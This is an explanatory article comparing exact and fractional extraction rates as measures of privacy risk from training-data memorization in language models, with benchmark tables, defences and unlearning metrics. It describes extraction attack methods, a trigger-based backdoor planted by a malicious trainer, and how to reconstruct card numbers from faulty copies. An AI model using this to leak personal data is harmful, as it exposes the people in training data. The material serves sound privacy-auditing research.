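# Exact-match and fractional extraction rates as measures of privacy risk in language models

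## What does a data extraction test do?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of documents, often copied from the public internet, that contain names, addresses, phone numbers and other details about real people. Most of what a model writes is new, but given the right opening words, it will sometimes continue with a word-for-word passage from its training data, which may contain personal details.

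A data extraction test measures how often a language model reproduces passages from its training data. The tester gives the model the beginning of each passage and checks whether it produces the rest. The exact extraction rate counts only endings that the model reproduces without error, while the fractional extraction rate gives partial credit for each piece of text that is correct and in the correct position. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that the technical reports for Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models also include extraction rates.

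### Tokens and decoding

A model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few digits. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. After "Her number is", digits would get most of the probability and "giraffe" almost none.

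A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks one token from that list and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Extraction researchers often set k to 40. Setting k to 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

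To get the probability of a whole continuation, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each computed on the assumption that all the earlier ones came out right:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of generating a passage verbatim is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 samples. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. A model that regularly produces a long passage verbatim must therefore give almost every token a probability close to 1, which is why verbatim output is interesting as evidence. Searching for such passages with greedy decoding takes little compute, but it is imperfect because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't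 always produce the most probable sequence.

### The prefix and suffix test

Suppose that an office email ended up in a model's training data, and that it included these invented lines:

> For anything to do with the March invoices, please ring Marta Ellison at home. Her number is 555-0142, and she prefers calls before noon.

The tester splits the passage into a prefix and a suffix, for example after "Her number is". The model gets the prefix as its prompt, with no instructions, and generates as many tokens as the suffix contains, normally by greedy decoding. The tester then compares the output with the suffix token by token. Under the exact-match rule, the output must be exactly "555-0142, and she prefers calls before noon." The tester repeats this for a few thousand passages, and the extraction rate is the share that match.

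In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when prompted with some k-token prefix that comes directly before it in the training data. They tested strings of 50 tokens, or about 127 characters or 25 words in the training data of the models they studied.

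Fifty tokens has become the usual length for both the prefix and the suffix. A public benchmark built from the Pile, an open collection of some 800 gigabytes of text, supplies 15,000 passages split this way. Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, used it to compute both the exact and the fractional rate. Other lengths are possible, and Hayes and colleagues mention work that used 32 tokens on each side, but short suffixes are too easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found that a model completes ten-token suffixes fairly often even in articles written after its training ended. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, looked for a length at which accidental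 overlap stops. They compared a large training set with news articles written after its creation and, leaving out direct quotations, found no shared run of more than 25 tokens. They doubled that number to 50 to be safe.

The strict rule is an awkward measure of privacy risk because it gives every token in the suffix the same weight. The sensitive part of the Ellison email, the phone number, takes up only a handful of tokens. Most of a 50-token suffix would be remarks about noon and invoices, which count as much as the phone number.

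### Memorization and extraction

People use "memorization" and "extraction" loosely, which causes a lot of confusion. A model has memorized a passage if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode the passage in a way that makes the model give it unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized passage. Cooper and colleagues stress in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model can memorize a passage even if no prompt reliably makes the model output it.

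A failed test is weak evidence that the model didn't memorize the passage. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested a model with 6 billion parameters on passages from its training data, using a sample that deliberately over-represented text with many duplicates. The model reproduced 33% of the suffixes when given 50 tokens of prefix and 65% when given 450. Only the prompt length had changed, so the shorter prompts had missed much of the text the model had memorized. A successful test isn't conclusive either, because a model can predict some text it never saw, such as the numbers from 1 to 100.

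Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that the amount a model memorizes doesn't limit the amount that can be extracted from it, or vice versa. They measured memorization by how much a model's score on a passage rises when the passage is in the training data. They used the usual kind of score, which depends only on the probabilities the model assigns along the passage itself. In one case they constructed, the training data clearly affected such a score, yet nobody could extract the secret. In another, a reserved trigger in the prompt made the model output the whole secret, though no score of this kind showed any memorization. The trigger case requires someone malicious to control the training, so it doesn't describe an ordinary model. But it shows that a score with no sign of memorization can't guarantee that nothing will be extracted.

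### Targeted and untargeted extraction

The test with Marta Ellison's number is an example of targeted extraction, in which the attacker has a prefix and wants the text that follows it. In untargeted extraction, the attacker accepts any training data the model outputs.

Untargeted extraction came first, at least on a large scale. Earlier attacks had mostly worked on small models in artificial setups. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tried to extract training data "indiscriminately" from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 200,000 samples by each of three methods, one of which was top-k sampling from an empty prompt, with k set to 40. Most of the output was not training data, so they ranked the samples by signs of memorization, such as a much higher probability under GPT-2 than under a smaller model.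 They then picked 1,800 candidates to check by web search and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorized. Many were news headlines, licences and log files, but 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 16 gave contact details of private persons.

Much of what untargeted extraction recovers is worthless to an attacker. Targeted attacks let an attacker go after a specific item, such as an email address, so *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) treats them as the more serious security problem.

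For a tester the difficulty is a different one. Finding 604 passages proves that GPT-2 memorized at least 604 passages, out of 40 gigabytes of text, and gives very little idea how many more there are. The prefix test of 2022 was a way around this. Carlini and colleagues started from the training data, so that they knew in advance what the right answer was, and could estimate what share of it a model would reproduce. They put the figure for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at 1% or more of the Pile. (They worked from samples of about 50,000 passages, because running the whole training set through the model would have kept one graphics processor busy for over 30 years.)

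Rates from the two kinds of extraction aren't directly comparable. The GPT-2 attack's rate, 604 out of 1,800, is a share of the attacker's candidates, while the prefix test's rate is a share of the passages that the tester chose. Nasr and colleagues use "discoverable memorization" for what a tester finds by prompting with the true prefix, and "extractable memorization" for what an attacker can get without access to the training data. Other authors call the prefix test "discoverable extraction".

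### The attacker behind the test

Whether an extraction rate indicates a real danger depends on the attacker. Security researchers describe the attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For extraction, it helps to split capabilities into what the attacker can access and what resources the attacker can use.

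An attacker may want one person's phone number, or any private text at all. A model can also output memorized text during honest use, with no attacker involved, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measures this directly by comparing prefix prompts with settings in which nobody is trying to extract anything.

According to NIST, "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". The prefix test assumes an attacker who has the exact words leading up to the secret, perhaps from a redacted copy of the document or from a form letter in which only the details change. Carlini and colleagues said when they introduced the test that they wanted to measure the worst case, "something that a practical attack cannot necessarily do". But even this attacker doesn't know the suffix, which the tester does. Che and colleagues distinguish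 between an adversary, who wants a secret they don't know, and an auditor, who knows the secret and is only measuring. The auditor can tell immediately that an output is right, while an adversary with ten different phone numbers still has to find out which one is Ellison's.

Even without the model, an attacker has some chance of guessing private data. If only the last four digits of a number are unknown and all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, ten different guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the right one. An extraction attack is useful to the extent that it improves on that chance.

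An attacker may have a chat window that returns only text, an interface that also reports token probabilities, or the model's weights. NIST calls attacks with minimal knowledge of the system black-box and those with full knowledge white-box. The GPT-2 attackers could compute the probability of any text but could not inspect the model's internals. Ozdayi and colleagues considered a stronger attacker, who has the weights and some known training passages and uses both to train an extra input that makes the model more likely to complete other training passages correctly.

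The last item is the query budget, the number of times an attacker can prompt the model. With greedy decoding, one query per prefix is enough because a second would return the same text. When a model samples its output, users can repeat a prompt until they reach any rate limit, and Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can often check a candidate card number or phone number by outside means. The standard test therefore assumes an unusual attacker, who already has the part of the victim's document that precedes the target text but queries the model only once.

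This person might get any of several answers about Marta Ellison. The model might continue "555-0142, but never call on a Friday", which fails the strict test but reveals her number. It might continue "555-0124, and she prefers calls before noon", where nearly every token is correct but the phone number is wrong. Or it might add a word at the start, "still 555-0142, and she prefers calls before noon", so that the whole suffix appears but each token is one place too late to match. The test has to define which of these count as successes.

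## How are the exact and fractional rates computed, and how do they compare on one model?

Both rates come from the same counts. Take N passages whose suffixes are all T tokens long, and let c be the number of positions in a suffix where the generated token equals the true one. Then:

exact extraction rate = (number of suffixes with c = T) / N

fractional extraction rate = (sum of c over all N suffixes) / (N × T)

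With 1,000 test passages and 50-token suffixes, the exact rate is a share of 1,000 suffixes and the fractional rate is a share of 50,000 tokens.

Ozdayi and colleagues used the exact rate as their main measure and put the fractional rate in an appendix, as "a more detailed assessment of risks". They reasoned that a few wrong tokens would ruin an attempt to steal a credit card number, because the thief needs all of it (though an attacker who can test several numbers may be able to correct a faulty one). They thought the fractional rate could be the better measure when an attacker only wants the meaning of a passage, which is often clear despite a few wrong tokens.

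### A worked example

Here are four invented suffixes from office emails. To keep the arithmetic short, each suffix has five tokens, and each word or number counts as one token.

| True suffix | Model's output | Correct positions |
|---|---|---|
| before noon on any weekday | before noon on any weekday | 5 |
| extension 0142 in the afternoon | extension 0124 in the afternoon | 4 |
| the parcel goes to Leeds | the invoice goes to accounts | 3 |
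| paid in full last March | now paid in full last | 0 |

One of the four outputs is perfect, so the exact rate is 25%. Across all four outputs, 12 of the 20 tokens are correct, so the fractional rate is 60%.

That 60% is a poor measure of how much private information the model revealed. The output with the wrong extension gets four points out of five, although the extension is the only private part. The parcel output gets its three points for "the", "goes" and "to", which a model could guess from ordinary English.

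*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) defines a "memorization score" as the share of correct positions in a single passage. The average of this score over passages of equal length is the fractional rate. In one of the paper's made-up examples, a patient record continues "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States". A model that writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom" scores 0.7 despite getting the first name, sex and country wrong.

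### Inserted and missing tokens

The invoice output in the last row of the table contains four of the five true words in order but scores zero, because the extra word at the start shifts each of the others one position out of place. If a model gets j tokens right, inserts one, and then continues perfectly, it scores about j out of T. One extra token halfway through a 50-token suffix lowers the score from 50 out of 50 to about 25, and a missing token has the same effect.

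This can rank an output that reveals private information below one that doesn't. The answer about Marta Ellison with "still" in front reveals her number but scores close to zero, while the one with the wrong number scores nearly full marks. Biderman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a defendant called Billy Bob is "on trial for tax fraud". The model's output gets his name right but then adds "really", so "on trial for tax" appears one position late. The output scores 0.3, with credit only for the name and the full stop.

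*Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) includes several failed extractions. In one, the model reproduced every word of a software licence but broke a line one word too late. The output realigned with the original a few tokens later, so it would lose only a few points on the fractional rate, but it counts as a complete failure on the exact rate. Edit distance, which treats an inserted token as a single error, handles such slips better whether or not the output realigns.

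### What one rate implies about the other

The exact rate e can't be larger than the fractional rate f, because each exact suffix contributes T correct tokens.

There is also a lower limit. A suffix that isn't exact has at least one wrong token, so there can't be more inexact suffixes than wrong tokens. The number of inexact suffixes is N(1 − e), and the number of wrong tokens is NT(1 − f). Dividing both by N gives 1 − e ≤ T(1 − f), and so:

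1 − T(1 − f) ≤ e ≤ f

For 50-token suffixes, the lower limit on the exact rate is above zero only when the fractional rate is above 98%. If the fractional rate is 99%, at least half of the suffixes must be exact, but if it is 63%, the exact rate could be anywhere from 0 to 63%. The exact rate doesn't determine the fractional rate either. If 45% of the suffixes are exact, the fractional rate could be anywhere from 45% to 98.9%.

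The range is this wide because the exact rate depends on how the errors are distributed among passages. Suppose model A gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Model B reproduces half of the passages perfectly and gets every token of the other half wrong, so both of its rates are 50%. Model B produces more complete passages than model A, though it gets only about half as many tokens right. Someone collecting phone numbers from form letters might therefore prefer to attack model B, while someone who wants the gist of as many documents as possible would learn far more from model A.

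### The results for GPT-Neo

Ozdayi and colleagues measured both rates on two GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The models are old and tiny by current standards, but they are a convenient example because the tests cover several conditions. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 passages for testing from the public benchmark of 15,000 Pile passages, and used the other 14,000 to train their attack and defence. They did this five times, with a new split each time. Under the plain prefix test with greedy decoding, the larger model reproduced 45.0% of the suffixes exactly and got 63.4% of the tokens right.

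The 45.0% was measured on passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so it does not estimate the rate for the Pile as a whole. The passages come from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a contest to recover suffixes from GPT-Neo 1.3B. According to *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, the organisers prompted GPT-Neo with the 100 tokens before each suffix and kept the passages where greedy decoding produced the suffix exactly. Contestants then got only the last 50 of those 100 tokens. The exact rate is therefore roughly the share of these passages that GPT-Neo still completes exactly with half the prompt. For comparison, Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia-12B, a larger model also trained on the Pile, reproduced 1.62% of the sequences in its training data when tested with 32-token prefixes and suffixes.

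The organisers thought that a strong enough attack should be able to complete every passage in the benchmark, and better attacks do recover more. Ozdayi and colleagues raised the exact rate of the 1.3B model to 54.3% with their trained extra input, and to 61.4% with a longer extra input and beam search, a decoding method that tracks several partial continuations at once. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) extracted 69% of the suffixes from the same model in *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*. An exact rate depends on the model, the set of passages and the way of generating text.

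#### How the errors fall

The two rates together show how close the inexact suffixes came to matching. Exact matches contribute 45.0 percentage points of the 63.4% fractional rate. The other 18.4 points come from the 55% of suffixes that weren't exact, so those suffixes matched on average in 18.4/55, or about a third, of their positions, which is around 17 of 50 tokens.

GPT-Neo is therefore much more like model B than model A. If each token had an independent 63.4% chance of being right, the model would produce a perfect 50-token suffix about once in eight billion attempts, but it produced one 45% of the time.

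Part of the reason is that the model has to continue from its own output. Yu and colleagues observed that one wrong token often makes the following tokens wrong too. In one of their examples, GPT-Neo correctly reproduces a sentence about commercial use from a Creative Commons notice. It then writes another sentence about commercial use, where the real notice moves on to a different condition, and never returns to the notice's text.

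Passages also differ in how well the model has memorized them. The benchmark exaggerates this difference because the organisers selected passages that GPT-Neo could already complete, but Biderman and colleagues found something similar without selecting passages this way. They had expected a model to have a roughly constant chance of getting each further token right, which would make high scores steadily rarer. Instead, Pythia-12B scored 1 on far more passages than a constant chance would produce. They concluded that the typical memorized passage continues well past the 32 tokens they had checked.

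#### The defence and the GPT-2 comparison

Ozdayi and colleagues also tested a defence for companies that offer a model through an online interface. The company puts a trained input, the size of a single token, in front of every user's prompt, without changing the model's weights. While this input is being trained, the method adjusts it to make the model's predictions worse whenever the model predicts the training passages too well. A threshold determines when this adjustment happens, and a higher threshold gives a stronger defence.

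GPT-2, which wasn't trained on the Pile, serves as a comparison on the same passages. The last column of the table shows the share of positions that matched in suffixes that weren't exact matches, using the formula above, (f − e)/(1 − e).

| Model | Exact rate | Fractional rate | Matching positions in inexact suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, no defence | 45.0% | 63.4% | 33% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, threshold 0.5 | 10.8% | 31.6% | 23% |
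| GPT-Neo 1.3B, threshold 0.75 | 2.2% | 17.1% | 15% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, threshold 1 | 1.0% | 12.8% | 12% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 1.9% | 16.6% | 15% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, no defence | 16.9% | 35.0% | 22% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, strongest defence | 0.1% | 8.7% | 9% |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.4% | 9.9% | 10% |

On the larger model, the strongest defence cut the exact rate by 97.7% but the fractional rate by only about 80%. The smaller drop in the fractional rate may reflect tokens the model can guess rather than partial copying that the defence failed to stop. GPT-2 was not trained on the Pile but still gets 16.6% of the tokens right, presumably because so much of any text is predictable. The strongly defended GPT-Neo is already below that, at 12.8%. If a model of this size can guess about 16.6% of the tokens, the defence removed all of the excess, and the fractional rate could not have been expected to fall by 97.7%.

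GPT-2 is only a rough guide to how much text a model can guess without having memorized it. OpenAI trained it on web pages, and some of the same text may be in the Pile, which would make the GPT-2 figure too high. The two successful extractions that Yu and colleagues print are both from software licences, which are widely copied online, so it isn't surprising that GPT-2 reproduces 1.9% of the benchmark exactly. The figure could also be too low, because GPT-2 is much worse than GPT-Neo at predicting ordinary text from the Pile, and a better model could guess more tokens without having memorized anything. A proper comparison needs matched controls, meaning similar text known not to be in the training data.

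The defence has other limits that neither rate shows. An exact rate of 1.0% still means that about ten of the 1,000 test passages came out word for word, and a low average doesn't protect the people in those passages. The researchers also tested the defence only against plain prefix prompts, because their stronger attack needs access to the model's weights, which users of an online interface don't have. The defence also made the model worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 16.9%.

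### When the rates rank models or attacks differently

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, reported both rates for ten models. For GPT-Neo and Pythia they used the same benchmark, and their figures for GPT-Neo 1.3B are within about one percentage point of the earlier ones. StarCoderBase is a family of models for programming, which they tested on a random sample of its training code. These are the results of the plain prefix test:

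| Model | Exact rate | Fractional rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 18.9% | 36.9% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 46.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 54.0% | 70.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.6% | 45.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.6% | 64.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.7% | 73.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.1% | 78.1% |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 6.2% | 23.2% |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 7.1% | 25.4% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 9.1% | 27.7% |

Within each model family, both rates rise with model size, but they can rank models from different families differently. GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduces more complete suffixes than Pythia 2.8B, but Pythia gets more tokens right, so neither model clearly leaks more on these measures. The rankings may differ because the organisers chose passages that were easy to extract from GPT-Neo, and Pythia need not have memorised exactly the same ones.

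The StarCoderBase rows involve no such selection, and their fractional rate is at least about three times the exact rate. For the larger GPT-Neo and Pythia models, it is less than twice the exact rate. The StarCoderBase models reproduce few code passages in full, but code is repetitive, so a model can get a fair number of tokens right in a file it hasn't memorized.

Wang and colleagues also tested extra inputs placed before the prefix, which sometimes affected the two rates differently. The trained input of Ozdayi and colleagues raised the exact rate of StarCoderBase 3B from 7.1% to 8.1% but lowered the fractional rate from 25.4% to 24.9%. With StarCoderBase 7B, a fixed string of irrelevant tokens cut the exact rate from 9.1% to 2.1%, while the fractional rate fell only from 27.7% to 24.3%. When both rates rose, the exact rate usually rose by more. For example, Wang and colleagues' own method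 more than doubled the exact rate of the smallest GPT-Neo model and raised its fractional rate by half. They suspect that their training objective favours verbatim copies.

Yu and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether the best attack depends on the measure. They compared about a dozen ways of generating and ranking suffixes from GPT-Neo 1.3B, using 1,000 test passages from the contest. They call the exact rate precision. They also report the Hamming distance, the number of positions where the output differs from the true suffix. For 50-token suffixes, the fractional rate is 1 minus the Hamming distance divided by 50.

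One method raised the fractional rate but lowered the exact rate. GPT-Neo uses each token's position in the text as an input. During training, a passage might be in the middle of a long block, whereas in an extraction test it comes at the beginning. Yu and colleagues therefore tried different starting positions for each prefix and kept the one that gave the prefix the highest probability under the model. The average number of wrong tokens fell from 26.9 to 21.2, which is equivalent to a rise in the fractional rate from 46% to 58%, but the exact rate fell from 19.5% to 16.4%. These figures come from a single trial, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a tester using only one rate would have adopted or rejected the method depending on which rate they chose.

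This was unusual. The best method in the same comparison combined predictions based on slightly different amounts of preceding text, and it won on both measures, with 47.4% of suffixes exact and 17.0 wrong tokens on average. The same setting also came first on both measures when they varied the number of beams in beam search or the randomness of the sampling. The one exception was a penalty for repeating tokens. A mild penalty gave the highest exact rate, but only by 0.3 percentage points, or three passages in a thousand, and no penalty at all gave the lowest Hamming distance. (Their baseline varies between experiments, from 19.5% to 37.0% exact, so it is only safe to compare results within one experiment.)

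Google Research scored the contest on exact matches only, ranking entries by the number of suffixes they got completely right before their hundredth wrong guess.

### Scoring each token after the true text

In all the tests so far, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Many researchers instead compute a share of correct tokens by having the model predict one token at a time. They record whether each token is right, then replace it with the true token before the next prediction, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions.

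With greedy decoding, the exact rate is the same whether the tester supplies the true text at each step or lets the model continue from its own output. The model's output matches the true text until the first mistake, so the two procedures are identical up to that point, and the mistake makes the suffix fail under both. The share of correct tokens can differ a great deal, and is usually higher when the tester keeps supplying the true text.

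Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, give an example with an invented identity number, 123 456 789. Given the first six digits and left to continue from its own output, the model writes 666, so all three digits are wrong. But if someone corrects the first 6 to a 7, the model supplies the 8 and the 9. Only one of the three digits needed correcting, which matters if the attacker can find that digit some other way.

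Chen and Shokri counted such errors for Pythia-6.9B on 7,000 passages from seven parts of the Pile, with ten-token suffixes. The model made no errors in 10.5% of the suffixes, one in 8.2% and two in 10.6%. Four and five errors were the most common counts, at about 16% each. The average works out to 3.9 errors per suffix, so about 61% of the tokens were right. GPT-Neo 1.3B had a similar token score, 63.4%, but its exact rate was more than four times as high. A token score of about 60% is therefore a poor guide to how many passages a model completes without error, although the two models can't be compared directly because the passages, suffix lengths and scoring all differed.

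This version of the measure is common in research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget selected data. It is usually called "Exact Memorization" there, a misleading name because the measure gives partial credit. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods, defines it as the proportion of tokens that match when each is predicted after the true text. *UNDIAL* (2024) calls essentially the same quantity "Memorization Accuracy" and computes it on passages from the extraction contest. Comparing published scores requires checking the formula, because a score of 0.6 could be the share of suffixes reproduced exactly, the share of freely generated tokens that match, or the share of tokens that match when predicted after the true text.

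The version with the true text has a weakness as a measure of privacy risk, because the tester gives the model most of the secret along the way. *LACUNA* (2026) applies it to personal data, including email addresses. A model given the name and the first half of the company in someone's address may easily predict the rest, but an attacker who wants the address wouldn't have those pieces to supply.

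The scores also tend to be high whether or not the model has memorized the text. *MEOW* (2024) found that Memorization Accuracy was close to 1 for text a model had learned, but also consistently high for text it hadn't seen.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows the same problem with a single example sentence. A model had learned that a fictitious author's father was a florist and the author's mother a game developer. After unlearning, it no longer predicted "florist", "game" or "developer", so both facts were gone. It still scored 0.67 because it correctly predicted the other six of the nine tokens, such as "was" and "a".

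They suggest comparing the score with a guessing baseline, computed by checking the model's predictions against tokens drawn at random from the text it is supposed to forget. On their data, the baseline is about 0.01. A score above this doesn't establish that a model has memorized the text, because the random tokens are drawn without regard to context. Any decent language model will guess "States" or "Kingdom" after "United" without having seen the patient's file.

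## When does an attacker need the exact string?

The argument that Ozdayi and colleagues made for the exact extraction rate, with card numbers as their example, has three steps:

1. Some data, such as card numbers, work only if every character is right.
2. A copy with a mistake in it is therefore worthless to an attacker.
3. So for data of this kind, only exact matches are a privacy risk.

An attacker usually needs the exact string to make use of it. A shop, for example, will turn down a card number with a wrong digit. But the attacker may be able to work out the right number from a faulty copy. How useful the copy is depends on the number of remaining candidates, which are the values the attacker would still have to consider.

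Even if the argument were sound, it would justify requiring an exact match only on the card number, not on the whole suffix. *Leak It* (2026) requires an exact match on the identifier alone. Its test set has 300 documents with an email address and 200 with a telephone number, and each prompt stops immediately before the identifier. A document counts as leaked if any of 32 sampled outputs contains the whole identifier, unless the model also produces that identifier after an unrelated prompt. By this standard, Pythia-6.9B leaked 83 of the 500 documents.

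### Counting the candidates for a card number

Most payment card numbers have 16 digits. The first six or eight identify the institution that issued the card, and the last is a check digit, computed from the other 15 with the Luhn algorithm to catch typing mistakes. To check a 16-digit number, the algorithm doubles every second digit, starting with the first, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number is valid if the total ends in 0.

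The invented number 9000 1234 5678 9016 passes the Luhn check because its doubled digits contribute 34 and the others 26, for a total of 60, which is a multiple of 10. If a model instead outputs 9000 1234 5678 9816, with an 8 where the 14th digit should be 0, the total is 68. The attacker then knows that the copy is wrong, but not which digit is wrong.

In each position, exactly one replacement digit makes the total end in 0. (This includes the doubled positions, because doubling and, where needed, subtracting 9 turns the ten digits into ten different values.) For example, the attacker could change the first digit to 5, the last to 8 or the 14th back to 0. The 16 positions therefore give 16 candidates, one of which is the real number. Without the check digit there would be 144, since each of the 16 digits could change to any of nine others.

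If two digits are wrong, there are 120 ways to choose their positions. For each pair of positions, the attacker can put any of ten digits in one, and the check then determines the other. Two of those ten combinations leave one of the digits as it was, and both digits are supposed to be wrong, so eight are left. That makes 120 × 8 = 960 candidates. (This assumes that the copy fails the check. A copy with two random errors passes by luck about one time in nine, and then there are 1,080.)

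With four wrong digits, there are 1,820 ways to choose their positions. For each choice, there are 6,561 ways to change all four digits, of which 656 produce a valid number. This gives 1,193,920 valid numbers in total.

Missing digits are much easier to recover than wrong ones if the attacker can see where the gaps are. Four gaps allow 10,000 combinations, and one in ten passes the check, so 1,000 candidates remain. An attacker who knows the first eight digits from the name of the bank only has to look for mistakes in the other eight, which leaves 8 candidates if one digit is wrong and 224 if two are.

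A dropped digit barely hinders an attacker trying to recover a 16-digit number. The digit could have been in any of 16 positions, and the checksum determines its value in each, so at most 16 candidates remain. The omission may still greatly lower the fractional score, because it shifts the digits that follow.

#### Wrong tokens and wrong digits

These counts are for digits, but extraction rates are computed over tokens, and a token can hold several digits. If a model splits numbers into groups of three, a card number takes five three-digit tokens and one single-digit token. If one three-digit token is wrong, the error could be in any of five places. Each allows 1,000 values, of which 100 pass the check, so about 500 candidates remain.

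One wrong token can therefore leave an attacker with 16 candidates or 500, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. The fractional rate counts a token with one wrong digit the same as a token with three wrong digits. If two three-digit tokens are wrong, about a million candidates remain, even though four of the six tokens are right.

#### What else a payment needs

Whether a thief could try these possible numbers depends on how soon the bank blocks failed attempts, and a payment usually requires more than the number. Online shops commonly ask for the expiry date and the card verification code, the three or four digits printed separately on the card. A thief who has the exact number but not the code still faces 1,000 possible three-digit codes, so the missing code is a bigger obstacle than one wrong digit in the number. An exact match on the number alone can therefore overstate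 the risk, unless the email that contained the number also contained the other details and the model reproduces them too.

### How much of a card number may be visible

The card industry has had to decide how much of a card number people can see before fraud becomes too easy. Its main standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), allows screens and receipts to show at most the issuer's digits and the last four, except to staff with a documented need to see more.

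Companies that store card numbers must make them unreadable, and one permitted method is truncation, which permanently deletes some of the digits. The council's guidance page *What are acceptable formats for truncation of primary account numbers?* gives the first six and last four digits as the most a company should normally keep. A business that needs more can keep up to the first eight digits and any other four of a 16-digit card number, according to *What's in a Number?*, a presentation by the council's standards officer (Sutcliffe, 2022).

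The normal limit leaves six unknown digits and 100,000 possible card numbers, while the looser one leaves 1,000 possible numbers. In another guidance page, *Are truncated Primary Account Numbers (PAN) required to be protected*, the council treats truncated numbers as safe enough that a system holding nothing else may fall outside the standard altogether, provided that the company keeps it properly separate from its other card data.

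By this standard, a model output with one wrong digit is a serious disclosure. It leaves 16 possible card numbers, while a company that truncates its card numbers has to leave at least 1,000. An output with two wrong digits leaves 960, which is still slightly more revealing than the rules allow. An output with four wrong digits at unknown places is less revealing than either kind of truncated number. All of these outputs count as zero in the exact-match rate. I wouldn't treat 1,000 as a proven boundary between harmless and harmful, though, since the limits also reflect what businesses need.

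The council also warns that pieces of a number that are harmless separately can be combined to reveal more of it. In Sutcliffe's example, one system keeps the first eight and last four digits, and another keeps the first ten and last two. Someone who sees both is missing only two digits, which leaves ten candidates. An attacker could similarly combine a language model's outputs if different prompts produced copies with mistakes in different places.

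PCI DSS describes rebuilding a card number as "a relatively trivial effort" for someone who has both the truncated number and a hash of the full one. A hash is a short value computed from the number, so an attacker can hash every candidate and see which one matches. A list of 1,000 candidates therefore offers little protection once the attacker can check them.

### Social Security numbers

An attacker may not need every digit of a US Social Security number to be correct. Acquisti and Gross (2009), in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, report that credit agencies were known to accept inquiries with only seven of the nine digits correct, because credit records contain so many errors. Their source for this dates from 2004, and the agencies may have become stricter since, but at that time a copy with two wrong digits could have worked without correction.

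The study's main finding is that an attacker could often predict much of a Social Security number without a copy of it. The first three digits depended on the state where a person applied, the next two followed a published order, and the last four ran in sequence. From 1989, most American babies got their numbers shortly after birth, so a number was closely related to where and when its owner was born.

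Acquisti and Gross worked out the pattern from a public file of dead people's numbers. To predict someone's first five digits, they took the most common combination among people born in the same state at around the same time. They estimated the last four from the trend in those people's numbers. They then tested the method on more than half a million records from the file, leaving out each record when predicting it:

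| Born | First five digits, one attempt | Whole number, fewer than 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1988 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 1989–2003 | 44% | 8.5% |

With two attempts, the share of the younger group whose first five digits were guessed correctly rose to 61%. Nine random digits have about 30 bits of uncertainty, or a billion possible values. For some states, the method reduced this to 11 bits, or about 2,000 values.

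This changes how useful a partial copy is to an attacker. Suppose a language model reproduces only the last four digits of a number belonging to someone in the younger group. Four digits out of nine is a poor fractional score and a failure on the exact rate. Yet those digits are the hardest to predict, and an attacker who knew the person's state and date of birth could often supply the rest in one or two guesses. The first five digits would be much less useful, because the attacker could often have predicted them anyway.

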